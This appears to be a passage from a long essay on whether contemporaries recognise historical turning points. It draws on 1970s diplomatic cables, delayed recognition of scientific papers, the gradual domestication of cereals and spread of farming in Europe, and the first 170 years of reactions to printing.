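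Historians value the cable partly because of what happened later and partly because they are now interested in a subject that earlier diplomatic historians mostly ignored. More facts about the 1970s would not have helped the model much. A reader at the time who cared about gay rights might well have seen that the review mattered, but would have been using a different standard of importance from the department's.

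### How good a test the cables are

The cables record events much smaller than turning points. A treaty negotiation or a coup can matter a great deal to historians of foreign policy without putting a large part of human life on a new course. A change as slow as the spread of farming would never have appeared as a single cable. The cables also all come from one government over seven years, so the figure of 43 describes American diplomats in the 1970s and can't be applied directly to people's judgments of the printing press or AI.

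The labels also may not capture well what diplomats thought. A cable may be urgent because a minister lands in two hours, or secret because it names an informant, even if its author expects everyone to forget it within a month. Officials marked cables for the secretary of state because he needed to read them, whether or not they expected historians to. Some of the 753 false alarms are therefore not failed predictions. Risi and colleagues call the score an imperfect proxy and suggest repeating the test on documents whose authors say more directly how important they think something is.

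The historians' choices are also an imperfect measure of importance. Emily Erikson, a sociologist at Yale who did not take part in the study, pointed out to Scientific American that they depended on the subjective judgment of a few people. The historians did not personally examine all of the nearly two million cables, and they were selecting documents for volumes on set subjects. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXVIII, Part 2*, for example, covers the organization of foreign policy, public diplomacy, and cultural affairs. A cable on one of these subjects might be included when a more consequential one on a subject with more cables to choose from was not. The historians may also have used labels such as "secret" to decide where to look, which would make the officials seem more prescient than they were.

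Nobody has measured how often a second team of historians would choose the same cables. If two teams agreed on only half of them, even a perfect judge of importance could not score much better than half. According to *Predicting The Past*, historians rarely test their own judgment explicitly. The paper proposes tournaments in which scholars would predict the contents of newly released documents, and these could be adapted to measure how often teams agree.

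### Sleeping beauties in science

Scientists leave a record of what they think is important when they cite one another's papers. Citations to most papers peak within a few years and then decline. A few papers, which researchers call "sleeping beauties", go almost unnoticed for decades and then suddenly become popular.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences. Earlier studies had set arbitrary limits, such as a minimum number of years asleep. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a "beauty coefficient", which they calculated as follows:

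1. Plot the paper's citations in each year, and draw a straight line from its first year to its best year.
2. For each year in between, measure how far the actual number of citations falls below the line.
3. Divide that gap by the number of citations in that year, or by 1 if there were none.
4. Add up the results.

In an invented example, a paper that goes uncited until it is 50 years old, and then gets 20 citations in its best year, has a coefficient of 490. If it had waited only ten years, the coefficient would be 90. A paper whose citations climb steadily to the same peak has a coefficient of 0. These are some of the highest real values:

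| Paper | Published | Awoke | Beauty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson, on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

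Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, in the sense that the coefficients form a continuous range with no gap between sleepers and ordinary papers. Extreme cases are still rare, since a coefficient of about 33 is enough to put a paper in the top 1%. Chance does not explain these cases. When the researchers randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

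Many sleepers were eventually cited because people in another field found a use for them. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleepers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of the friendships in a small group that later split in two. Hardly anyone cited it for some thirty years, until network researchers adopted his data as a standard test for their methods. Much of the paper's value depended on a field that barely existed when it came out, so the anthropologists who passed over it were not necessarily poor judges of anthropology. They faced the kind of obstacle Danto described.

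Papers that go unrecognized for a long time usually stay that way. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), Anthony van Raan cited his earlier finding that, for papers with almost no citations, the chance of later recognition falls steeply as the years pass. Dismissing a neglected paper is therefore nearly always correct, which makes the exceptions, known as "sleeping beauties", hard to find. Inventors may find some of them before scientists do. Van Raan reported that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which he wrote with Jos Winnink, examines whether patents in medicine, too, tend to cite neglected papers before scientists rediscover them.

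Some early work on delayed recognition and citation data was itself recognized late. Eugene Garfield, who pioneered the use of citation data, discussed delayed recognition in a 1980 article and co-wrote a 2004 piece that called it a myth. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that the 1980 article had received only 10 citations by 2004. It gained 187 more after van Raan published a paper that year introducing the name "sleeping beauty", and about three quarters of the works that cited it after that also cited van Raan's paper. According to Ke and colleagues, Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index was also a sleeping beauty for almost fifty years. Researchers still use the beauty coefficient. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) applies it to papers that open new areas of research, on the theory that other scientists need time to see what to do with them.

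A paper with few citations may still have been noticed. Niels Bohr published a reply to the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper within months, so physicists knew about it in 1935. Citations are also an unreliable measure of lasting importance, because the yearly count for most sleepers falls quickly after its peak. Most of the papers at the top of the list describe laboratory methods or statistical tools, which are useful but hardly turning points.

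The coefficient also can't show how often scientists exaggerate a paper's importance. It ignores whatever happens after a paper's best year, so it doesn't distinguish a paper that was widely cited at once and then forgotten from one that became a classic immediately. Ke and colleagues also left out nearly 13 million papers that nobody had cited. If some of those papers deserved recognition, no study of citations can count how many were overlooked.

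### Thomas Bell and the papers of 1858

The best-known example of failing to recognize a scientific discovery is a remark by Thomas Bell, a dental surgeon and naturalist who was president of the Linnean Society of London. On 1 July 1858 the society's secretary read out papers by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace on natural selection. Bell chaired the meeting, as the society's proceedings, transcribed by Darwin Online (2011), show. In his address of 24 May 1859, quoted in Today in Science History's *Thomas Bell Quotes*, he said that the past year had produced work of interest and value, but none of the "striking discoveries which at once revolutionize, so to speak, the department of science" they concern.

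The usual view is that Bell did not recognize the importance of what he had heard. The Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018) shares this view and adds that the papers' significance became evident only when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. That book came out in November 1859, six months after Bell spoke.

The remark can be read in at least two other ways. The Wallace Fund's *Today is the 159th Anniversary* (2017) argues that Bell, who opposed evolution, probably meant it as a slight. If so, he had noticed the papers and chose to belittle them. *The famous Linnean Society meeting* (2022) argues that Bell's address may need reassessment, because the papers described natural selection but said little about the origin of new species. On that view, the full theory appeared only in the book, and Bell was more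 or less right about the papers. He also denied only that any discovery had revolutionized a science "at once", which was true.

Bell is famous for this remark because it turned out to be wrong about that year. Presidents of learned societies could say the same in most years and be correct, and nobody would quote them.

Other people did notice the papers. The Wallace Fund quotes Darwin's biographer Janet Browne, who found that several magazines reprinted them in whole or in part and that they drew more published comments than people usually assume. The young naturalist Alfred Newton sat up late reading them and found "a perfectly simple solution" to problems that had troubled him for months. The botanist Joseph Hooker remembered intense interest at the meeting. But Newton described his reaction only afterwards, and Hooker was writing 28 years later about a meeting he had helped arrange, so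 hindsight may have affected both accounts. The anatomist Richard Owen's comments are firmly dated to September 1858, when he praised Wallace's explanation of how one variety replaces another but denied that it accounted for the origin of species.

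## The beginning of farming, a change slower than a lifetime

The first farmers in southwest Asia were part of a change that took roughly a hundred generations, so none of them saw more than a small part of it. When farming later spread into Europe, newcomers usually brought it, so the people already living there had much more to notice.

### How slowly wheat and barley changed

The ears of wild wheat and barley fall apart when they ripen and scatter their seed. Domesticated ears hold together until somebody threshes them, so the plants depend on people to sow them. Wild ears have smooth scars where they break, while domesticated ears have rough ones. Archaeologists can count these scars on charred remains from sites of different ages to estimate how fast the share of ears that hold together rose.

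Researchers once expected a quick change. Experiments with einkorn, an early wheat, suggested that people could have domesticated it in 20 to 200 years. But Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, estimated that the documented change took about 3,000 years. Barley was almost entirely wild before 9500 BC. Non-shattering ears, the domesticated form, made up as much as 30% at a few sites between 9000 and 8500 BC, and all of the ears at some sites after 7400 BC. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) had earlier estimated at least 2,000 to 2,500 years in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*.

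This is what those figures mean for one generation, if the share of non-shattering ears rose evenly from 0% to 100%:

| Time the whole change took | Average rise in 25 years |
|---|---|
| 20 years | The whole change |
| 200 years | 12.5 percentage points |
| 2,000 years | 1.25 percentage points |
| 3,000 years | 0.8 percentage points |

Nobody could have seen a rise of 0.8 percentage points by looking at a field. To tell 30% from 31% with any confidence, a farmer would have had to count about 17,000 ears in one year and another 17,000 a generation later. Even then, a different harvest date or a heatwave could have changed the mix by more than that.

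The pace of change varied. Selection for non-shattering barley and wheat was strongest between 8500 and 7500 BC, and in the northern Levant it rose steeply as new kinds of sickle came into use. Allaby and colleagues' estimate for barley there implies that non-shattering plants left roughly 0.5% more offspring each year than the others. If half the plants were non-shattering, that advantage would raise their share by about three percentage points in 25 years, which would still be very hard to see.

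*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) describes cereals from el-Hemmeh, a village site in southern Jordan. The settlement of about 9400–8700 BC had wild cereals, and the one of about 7500–7000 BC had domesticated ones. Between those two periods the average barley grain widened only from 2.40 to 2.47 millimetres. The weeds found with the earlier cereals suggest that people did not till the ground every year. They may instead have kept grazing animals off the wild stands and resown them from time to time, in which case there was no obvious day on which gathering became farming.

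Villagers could still have noticed new things, such as a neighbour sowing saved grain or using a better sickle. They would have found it much harder to recognize any of these as the start of an epoch, because each was a small improvement to a familiar way of getting food. Even domesticated crops could remain a minor source of food for a long time. According to Fuller and colleagues, people in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by about 4,000 years ago but only began to favour them over wild nuts some 2,000 years later.

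Some researchers reject the slow chronology altogether. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, defend the possibility that people domesticated cereals quickly and on purpose. A wheat plant with only one of the two relevant mutations has an ear that shatters at the top and holds together at the bottom. A single ear can therefore leave both kinds of scar, and the mixture at a site may depend on when people harvested. Hunter-gatherers could also have noticed these half-shattering plants and seen their value. Fully non-shattering plants are so rare in the wild that the researchers found none in 20 years of surveys in Israel.

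If they are right, some of the first farmers did notice that they were doing something new, since a person who picks out an unusual plant and sows its seed knows they are doing it. Their objection is good for wheat but seems weaker for barley, where one mutation can keep the whole ear together and the remains show the same slow rise. Whitlam and colleagues describe slow domestication as widely accepted. Even a quick and deliberate domestication would show only that people noticed the new crop, not that they had any idea what it would lead to.

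### The spread across Europe

Farming began to spread into Europe about 9,000 years ago and reached the north about 5,500 years ago (Fort, 2015, *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*). *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) used radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites to estimate an average speed of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year. That is 15 to 33 kilometres in a generation, so a person might have seen farmers settle the next valley but would not have lived long enough to see farming spread across the continent.

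Farming spread unevenly around this average, with jumps and long halts. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025), Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues simulated the spread through central Europe and could match the genetic evidence only by including occasional moves of about 800 kilometres. Further north, farmers stopped for about a thousand years before entering southern Scandinavia.

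Farming spread across Europe mainly because farmers moved and had children, and only rarely because they taught it to foragers. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) estimated in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* that fewer than 0.1% of farmers converted a forager in any given year. In a community of 200 farmers, that is less than one convert every five years. There were exceptions, such as the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine, where *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* (2023) reports that the same population continued for 4,000 years.

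### What a forager in Denmark or Britain could have seen

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the DNA of 100 people who lived in Denmark over a span of 7,300 years. The foragers' ancestry hardly changed for more than four millennia. Then, around 3950 BC, farmers of largely Anatolian descent arrived and replaced most of the population. Crops and livestock abruptly replaced seafood as the main source of protein. The new farmers had some forager ancestry, but nearly all of it came from outside Denmark. Local forager ancestry appears in only some of them, mostly after about 3450 BC, and amounts to less than about 10%.

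Foragers in Denmark had probably heard of farmers before any settled nearby. Foreign axes found in Denmark suggest trade with farming communities south of the Baltic. The farmers who settled there brought livestock, grain, new kinds of pottery and polished flint axes, and within about a century people were building long burial mounds of wood and earth.

Dragsholm Man, who died between about 4000 and 3710 BC, lived through this change. He was descended from local foragers, but he ate a farmer's diet and was buried with a farmer's grave goods. He almost certainly noticed the incoming farmers, since he had taken up their way of life.

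The dates are too coarse to show how much changed while he was alive. The range for his death is nearly 300 years wide, and a change that looks abrupt to an archaeologist may have taken several generations. Allentoft and colleagues think people of forager ancestry persisted for decades and perhaps centuries after the farmers came. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* (2018) reports foragers with no farmer ancestry in central Poland as late as 4300 BC.

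People would have had trouble recognizing the spread of farming from the landscape. Pollen from a lake on Zealand, Denmark's largest island, shows that birch and hazel at first replaced the old forest, while the amount of open land barely changed. Clearance intensified only around 3700 BC, ten generations after the farmers arrived, and by about 3550 BC the forest was growing back. Someone living then might reasonably have concluded that farming was in retreat.

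Farming reached Britain around the same time, in about 4000 BC, and DNA again suggests that newcomers brought it. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (2026) models the ancestry of Britain's early farmers as a mixture of continental farmers and western European foragers. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* (2022) dates the mixing to about 5000 BC, which suggests that much of it happened before the farmers crossed the sea. *East Anglian early Neolithic monument burial linked to contemporary Megaliths* (Scheib, Hui and colleagues, 2019) describes a monument in Cambridgeshire where farmers were burying their dead by 3762–3648 BC.

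LaPolice and colleagues cite evidence that early farmers contributed more than 75% of people's ancestry everywhere in Neolithic Europe. A later migration to Britain, between about 2500 and 2000 BC, brought an even larger turnover of more than 90%. *The return of the Beaker Folk* (2021) warns that even a turnover this large could have come from either a sudden colonization or a slow drift of people. The same caution applies to the arrival of the first farmers, which would have looked very different to a forager in each case.

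A forager in Denmark or Britain could easily have noticed new neighbours, and might well have thought their arrival the most important thing that ever happened to his people. He could have been right without knowing that farmers were replacing foragers across a continent. The farmers hadn't seen farming begin either. By the time they reached Denmark, some villages in southwest Asia had been growing fully domesticated barley for more than 3,000 years, so to the settlers farming was how their ancestors had always lived.

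### What silence and bones can show

Neither the first farmers nor the foragers of Europe could write, so they would have left no written testimony whether or not they recognized the change. The lack of testimony is therefore not evidence either way, and any estimate of the share of turning points that people recognized has to leave farming out.

Archaeologists can learn a good deal about what people did. Chemical traces in bones show what they ate and sometimes suggest that they grew up elsewhere. Graves show how communities treated their members. *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking* (2024) reports that people with recent forager ancestry usually received a farmer's burial in early farmers' cemeteries in central Europe. The farmers had presumably accepted them. Tsoupas and colleagues also mention massacre sites, mass graves and abandoned settlements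 from a later crisis among the farmers of central Europe. The survivors surely noticed that crisis, but their bones cannot show whether they connected it with farming.

The change to farming in southwest Asia took longer than a lifetime, so nobody could have watched all of it. Probably nobody there saw it as the start of a new epoch, especially since they had no concept of agriculture as a stage of history. This inference rests on what people could have seen, not on anything they said. It is weaker for later slow changes, such as the modest growth of industrializing Britain, because by then people could write down figures and compare them with old ones.

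### The debate between Sheep and Grain

The Sumerians of southern Mesopotamia wrote about a time before farming. The Electronic Text Corpus of Sumerian Literature's *The debate between Sheep and Grain* translates a poem that begins before the gods had created sheep or grain. World History Encyclopedia's *The Debate Between Sheep and Grain* reprints its description of people who "did not know about eating bread". In the poem, they went naked, ate grass with their mouths like sheep and drank from ditches.

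This is very unlikely to be a memory of life before farming, although it sounds like one. CDLI, an online catalogue of cuneiform tablets, lists a copy from the city of Nippur that dates from about 1900–1600 BC, more than 5,000 years after some villages had fully domesticated barley. The poem may be older than this copy, but farming was already thousands of years old when writing began.

The poem's details look more like invention than memory, though storytellers could in principle have passed a memory down. The poet seems to have imagined early people by removing bread and cloth from the life he knew. Real foragers did not graze; those at el-Hemmeh gathered wild barley, emmer wheat, pulses, figs and pistachios. Peleg and colleagues note that people were collecting wild cereals in quantity 23,000 years ago.

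The poem is still good evidence that the people who copied it ranked farming very highly. They thought grain and sheep separated their life from something close to an animal's. But they were looking back on farming's results, as later historians do.

### Childe's revolution

The idea of farming as a revolution came from the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe. According to an article on the history site Age of Revolutions (2020), he introduced the idea of prehistoric revolutions in 1934, when he wrote of "that revolution whereby man ceased to be purely parasitic". His book *Man Makes Himself* brought the idea to a wide audience in 1936. *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe* traces the intellectual roots of his "neolithic revolution", one of three revolutions in his model of history.

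Scholars still disagree about whether to call the beginning of farming a "revolution". The Age of Revolutions article criticizes people for adopting the idea of revolutionary change at specific points in the past without thinking much about its assumptions. Archaeologists who study the cereals now mostly describe a protracted process. Yet LaPolice and colleagues open their 2025 paper with "The Neolithic Revolution", and *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) uses the word in its title.

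Much of this dispute is about whether a revolution has to be fast. The word "revolution" suits farming's consequences, because farming fed every city and state that followed. It also fits the pace of change in Denmark fairly well, because people there could have watched strangers arrive and take over the land. But it is misleading for southwest Asia, where it suggests that the first farmers overlooked something dramatic. At el-Hemmeh, the last wild harvests that archaeologists have found are some 1,200 years older than the first domesticated ones.

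## What people said about printing in its first 170 years

Unlike the first farmers, the first people to see printed books could write down what they thought of them, and many did. The comments in this section run from the 1450s, when Johannes Gutenberg printed a Latin Bible in Mainz, to 1620, when Francis Bacon named printing as one of three inventions that had changed the world. People noticed printing almost at once, and some ranked it very highly within twenty years, but few described its wider effects before they occurred.

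### The first reports

The earliest surviving comment comes from Aeneas Silvius Piccolomini, a bishop who later became Pope Pius II. In October 1454 he attended an imperial assembly in Frankfurt, where a "miraculous man" was offering Bibles for sale. He described them on 12 March 1455 in a letter to a cardinal in Rome. *Introducing the Early European Print collection* (Gandy, 2025) quotes the letter in a translation from Eric White's biography of Gutenberg, which draws on a 1996 article by Martin Davies.

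Piccolomini had seen only unbound sections, but he thought the lettering was clear enough for the cardinal to read without glasses. Witnesses told him that 158 or perhaps 180 copies were complete. He doubted he could get one, because people said buyers had taken them all before the work was finished. He also confirmed what somebody had already written to him about the man, so news of the Bibles was travelling by letter within months.

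He noticed two of the things that made printing different, the accuracy of the text and the number of copies, but he did not speculate about what the invention might lead to. He also did not call the Bibles cheap, and they weren't. Kohl's *The World of Early Printing and Vassar College* reports an estimate that a paper copy cost about 20 gulden, when a master craftsman earned 20 to 30 gulden a year.

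Only two other fifteenth-century documents seem to mention this Bible, according to the University of Oxford's *The Gutenberg Bible*. One is the record of a November 1455 lawsuit in which Gutenberg's backer, Johann Fust, demanded repayment of loans for "the work of the books". The other is a Cologne chronicle of 1499, which repeats an old printer's recollection that Gutenberg invented printing in 1450. Of the three documents, only the chronicle links Gutenberg's name to a printed Bible. It is weak evidence of what people thought in the 1450s, because it was written after printing had clearly succeeded.

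Far more people saw a printed indulgence than a printed Bible. The Church sold these certificates, which promised remission of punishment for sins, to raise money for the defence of Cyprus. One version was probably the first printed text that thousands of people saw, according to Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz*. Gandy describes an indulgence that a couple bought in Cologne two weeks before Piccolomini wrote his letter. A buyer who cared about the pardon had little reason to comment on the lettering.

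Gutenberg never put his name in any book, as Alfred Pollard observed in *An Essay on Colophons* (1905). Several printers connected with him were almost as reticent. Pollard suspected that they wanted to keep the method secret and limit competition. If so, we can't tell from their silence how important they thought printing was.

Fust and his partner Peter Schoeffer did the opposite. In the colophon, or closing note, of their 1457 Psalter, they announced that they had made it by "an ingenious invention of printing and stamping without any driving of the pen". That statement amounts to noticing. In the colophon of the *Catholicon*, a Latin dictionary printed at Mainz in 1460, the printer, probably Gutenberg, wrote that God had raised Germany above all other nations by the gift of printing. In a 1475 colophon, Schoeffer wrote that Providence had thought antiquity unworthy of the art but had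 granted it to his own time. The 1460 and 1475 colophons come close to ranking. They were also advertising, so they show what printers expected buyers to find impressive.

### Praise and complaint in Italy

In 1469 the government of Venice gave a German printer, Johannes of Speyer, a five-year monopoly on printing in its territory. The councillors called the art "unique and particular to our age and entirely unknown to the ancients". Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's Venetian monopoly (1469)*, doubts that they foresaw its effects. Venice routinely gave monopolies to immigrants with useful skills, and this one would have kept out every other printer. Johannes died within months and the monopoly lapsed. At least fifty printers worked in the city over the next decade or so.

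Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* collects other Italian comments from the same years. These are some that have firm dates:

| Year | Writer | Comment | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1468 | Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, a bishop | Printing is a "holy art", and even the poorest can now build a library | Noticing |
| 1470 | Niccolò Perotti, a scholar | Printed books are so inaccurate that it would have been better not to print them | Noticing |
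| 1471 | Nicolaus Gupalatinus, a Venetian doctor | Printing is a "miracle unheard of in all previous ages" | Ranking |
| 1489 | Guiniforte Boccaccino of Pavia | Humanity owes as much to the inventors of printing as to the inventors of baking | Ranking |

Some writers also tried to measure the change. The scholar Benedetto Brugnoli, who died in 1502, said that twenty men could now print more books in a month than a hundred could once have copied in a year. That would make each worker at least sixty times as productive. An early printer boasted that a printing shop produced more in a day than a scribe did in a year, which is about right according to the University of Oxford's account.

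The surviving comments may make people seem more enthusiastic than they were. Bussi edited books for the first printers in Rome, so he had an interest in their success. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, in her 2011 book *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, pointed out that opponents of printing were at a disadvantage because the other side controlled the best means of publicity. (The quotations from that book here come from a set of reading notes, Whiki's *Eisenstein 2011*.)

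The fiercest opponent was Filippo de Strata, who lived in a convent on the Venetian island of Murano and copied manuscripts. In an address to Doge Nicolò Marcello, written between August 1473 and December 1474, and in a poem some twenty years later, he attacked printers as greedy, drunken foreigners. "The pen is a virgin," he wrote, but "the printing press is a whore." He asked the Doge to ban printing altogether. Engelsberg Ideas summarizes his reasons:

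- Printers were putting scribes out of work.
- They worked in such haste that their books were full of errors, and half-educated readers of these books would think themselves fit to teach Latin.
- They sold indecent books, such as Ovid's love poetry, because these made money.
- With the Bible in Italian, ignorant people would start to interpret it for themselves instead of relying on priests.

The complaint about errors was fair. In 1471 a very inaccurate edition of Ovid came out in Bologna. Because it was first, it drove a much better edition from Rome off the market a few months later.

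Filippo's fear about the Bible comes closest to real foresight in the early testimony. Even if it appeared only in the later poem, he was some two decades ahead of Martin Luther's protest of 1517, after which Protestants used printed Bibles and pamphlets to challenge the Church's authority. But he expected scattered error among simple people and gave no hint of rival churches backed by princes. He also wrote against the French and against organ music in church, and with so many objections, he was likely to be right about some of them by chance.

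The Florentine scholar Bartolomeo della Fonte, an admirer of printing who died in 1513, also foresaw one of its effects. He thought printers could "confer eternity" on books, because a text that existed in many copies was less likely to be lost. Eisenstein later gave preservation special importance among the effects of print. Filippo and della Fonte each saw only one part of what was coming, but Tyler Cowen still slightly overstates the case when he says that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes to come.

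### Scribes, poets and censors

In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes* to persuade monks to keep copying books by hand. He argued that writing on parchment could last a thousand years, while a printed paper book could be expected to last two hundred at most. He had the work printed in Mainz in 1494. Trithemius had noticed printing, but he misjudged how long paper would last. Paper copies of Gutenberg's Bible are still in libraries after more than 550 years.

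The poet Sebastian Brant published a Latin poem in 1498 praising the printers of the Rhineland. He wrote that books only kings and rich men could once have owned were now found in modest houses. Brant had good reason to be grateful, since print had made his satire *The Ship of Fools* famous all over Europe. He was describing a change that had already happened, so the poem is evidence that he noticed it and warmly approved, but not that he foresaw what would follow.

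Censorship orders are better evidence than praise that the authorities took printing seriously, because somebody has to enforce an order. In the mid-1480s the archbishop of Mainz forbade anyone to print or sell German translations that a panel of scholars had not approved. Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers in 1487 to submit books for approval, and Pope Leo X issued a similar decree in 1515, in which he also praised printing as a gift from God. The censors shared Filippo's worry about what ordinary people would read, but thought supervision would be enough.

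Printers had little supervision before 1500. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) cites historians who found that governments, guilds and the Church left printers almost free to set up where they liked. Venice did not appoint an official to check books until 1515, and Kostylo reports that the main aim was to get accurate editions that would sell.

### What churchmen and Protestants expected

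Many churchmen hoped that printing would make worship uniform. Eisenstein found that local differences between prayer books had long troubled them and that the prospect of identical copies excited them. The monks of St. James in Mainz, whose group of monasteries had reformed its liturgy, commissioned a new Psalter from Fust and Schoeffer, who finished it in August 1459. Princeton University Library's *Fust and Schoeffer in Mainz* describes this commission and the firm's work in 1461, when two men claimed to be archbishop of Mainz and it printed official notices for both sides. The dispute ended with the capture of the city and hundreds of deaths.

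The Franciscan preacher Bernardino da Feltre, who died in 1494, thought God had shed so much light through print that people no longer had any excuse for sin. Churchmen were right that a press could produce identical service books, but they did not see that it could also print identical copies for anyone who paid, including their enemies. Dittmar cites historians who argue that the Reformation could not have spread without printing, and pamphlets made Luther the first best-selling author.

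Protestants ranked printing even higher than Catholics had, but they did not expect centuries of growing knowledge to follow. Luther's dinner guests wrote that he called it God's last and greatest gift, a final flame before the end of the world. They published their notes only after his death, so the wording is less certain than a dated letter's. Eisenstein found that Protestants celebrated printing as a sign that the last days were near and that Antichrist, whom they identified with either the pope or the Turks, would soon fall.

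John Foxe, an English Protestant who had worked for four years as a proofreader in Basel, wrote in the 1570 edition of his *Book of Martyrs* that either the pope must abolish printing or printing would root him out. Foxe was right that Rome could not contain the new ideas, but the papacy still exists. Like H. G. Wells on the First World War, these Protestants saw that something enormous was happening but were badly wrong about how it would end.

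### Bacon's three inventions

In Aphorism 129 of his *Novum Organum* (1620), Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass were unknown to the ancients and "have changed the appearance and state of the whole world". Kohl quotes the passage and notes that Eisenstein opened an early article on printing with it.

This is a very clear example of ranking, but it came late. Bacon was as far from Gutenberg's Bible as a reader in 2026 is from about 1860. He wrote in the past tense, after a century of religious conflict in which both sides had used the press, and describing what an invention has done takes much less foresight than predicting what it will do. He was also putting a common opinion into a memorable sentence. The Venetian councillors had already called printing unknown to the ancients in 1469, and Eisenstein found that sixteenth-century writers regularly celebrated it alongside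 newly discovered stars and continents.

### The unacknowledged revolution

Eisenstein's best-known claim, that printing was an "unacknowledged revolution", seems to contradict all this praise. The phrase comes from the title of the first chapter of *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Yet in her 2011 book she concluded that favourable responses to printing in Europe "far outweighed negative ones". She found little evidence that anyone rejected printing completely, which makes Filippo unusual, and she dismissed as baseless the stories of hostile monks and of crowds crying witchcraft.

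Scholars, churchmen and printers welcomed printing in its first decades, and it was modern historians who failed to acknowledge the change. When Eisenstein began her research in the 1960s, she could not find one book, or even a long article, that surveyed the consequences of the change from manuscripts to print. She meant mainly the consequences for people who could already read, such as professors who had previously worked from handwritten copies.

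Much like Gupalatinus in 1471, historians had ranked printing highly without working out its effects in detail. Dittmar quotes Myron Gilmore, who wrote in 1952 that printing brought about the most radical transformation in the conditions of intellectual life in the history of western civilization.

Eisenstein's list of the main features of print culture includes wider distribution, standardization, preservation, the reorganization of texts and the collection of data. Bussi described wider distribution in 1468, churchmen looked forward to standardization, and della Fonte expected preservation. Anyone could work out these three effects by thinking about a large stack of identical books. The early comments quoted here do not mention the last two, which depended on what scholars did once they owned many books and could compare them. Eisenstein connected those habits with the work of Copernicus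 and Galileo, which nobody in the 1460s could have foreseen.

### What people in printing cities could have seen

Economists had found no effect of printing on productivity or on income per person. Gregory Clark called its impact on the whole economy "unmeasurably small", because books were such a small part of it. Dittmar looked for an effect in individual cities instead. Most cities of the period have no income records, so he used population, because prosperous cities attracted migrants. He concluded that cities where printers had set up presses before 1500 grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

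His method had several steps:

1. He identified 205 cities that had presses by 1500, using library catalogues and histories of printing.
2. He compared their growth with that of other cities, allowing for differences such as size, political institutions, universities, and access to rivers and the sea.
3. He checked whether the printing cities had already been growing faster between 1400 and 1500. They had not, to any significant degree.
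4. He used distance from Mainz to deal with the possibility that printers had chosen cities with good prospects.

The last step depends on the secrecy of early printing. For decades, nearly everyone who could cast metal type had learned from Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices, so cities close to Mainz were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz was not significantly related to growth before 1500, but after 1500 the closer cities grew faster. If closeness to Mainz helped a city only by bringing it a press, the difference measures the effect of printing. Dittmar found no significant result when he repeated the test with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg.

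In his main comparison, a printing city ended the century about 21% larger than a similar city without a press. The method based on distance gave 78%, but the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a city three times as large. The advantage was heavily concentrated in ports. In one sample, it depended on only 16 ports with presses, and inland cities with presses had no significant advantage.

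The following figures, calculated here from Dittmar's, show how much of this a person could have noticed in 25 years:

| Change | Size over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Fall in book prices, 1450–1500 | 42% |
| Extra growth of a printing city, main comparison | 5% |
| Extra growth of a printing city, distance method | 16% |

Bussi and Brant praised the fall in book prices, which anyone who bought books could see. If a city of 10,000 grew by an extra 5% over a generation, it gained 500 more people, or about 20 a year. Plague, war or a good harvest could easily have hidden so small a difference. To find it, Dittmar needed population estimates for hundreds of cities a century apart, which nobody had in 1600.

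Some people did see how print might help trade. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, opens with its author saying that young men who hoped to become merchants had often asked him to write down the principles of arithmetic. Dittmar thinks books like this one, which taught merchants to calculate interest and exchange currencies, explain part of the growth of the ports. The author's remark shows that he had noticed a demand for lessons, but not that he expected his readers' cities to outgrow their neighbours.

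### How much printing caused

Dittmar's results do not show that printing made Europe as a whole much richer. Deaths outnumbered births in cities at the time, so cities grew only when people moved there. If migrants chose a city with a press over one without, the first city grew partly at the second's expense. Dittmar assumes that presses did not slow growth elsewhere, and he offers some evidence for this. On that assumption, printing accounts for 18% to 68% of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century. Without that assumption, Clark could be right about the whole economy even if Dittmar is right about the cities.

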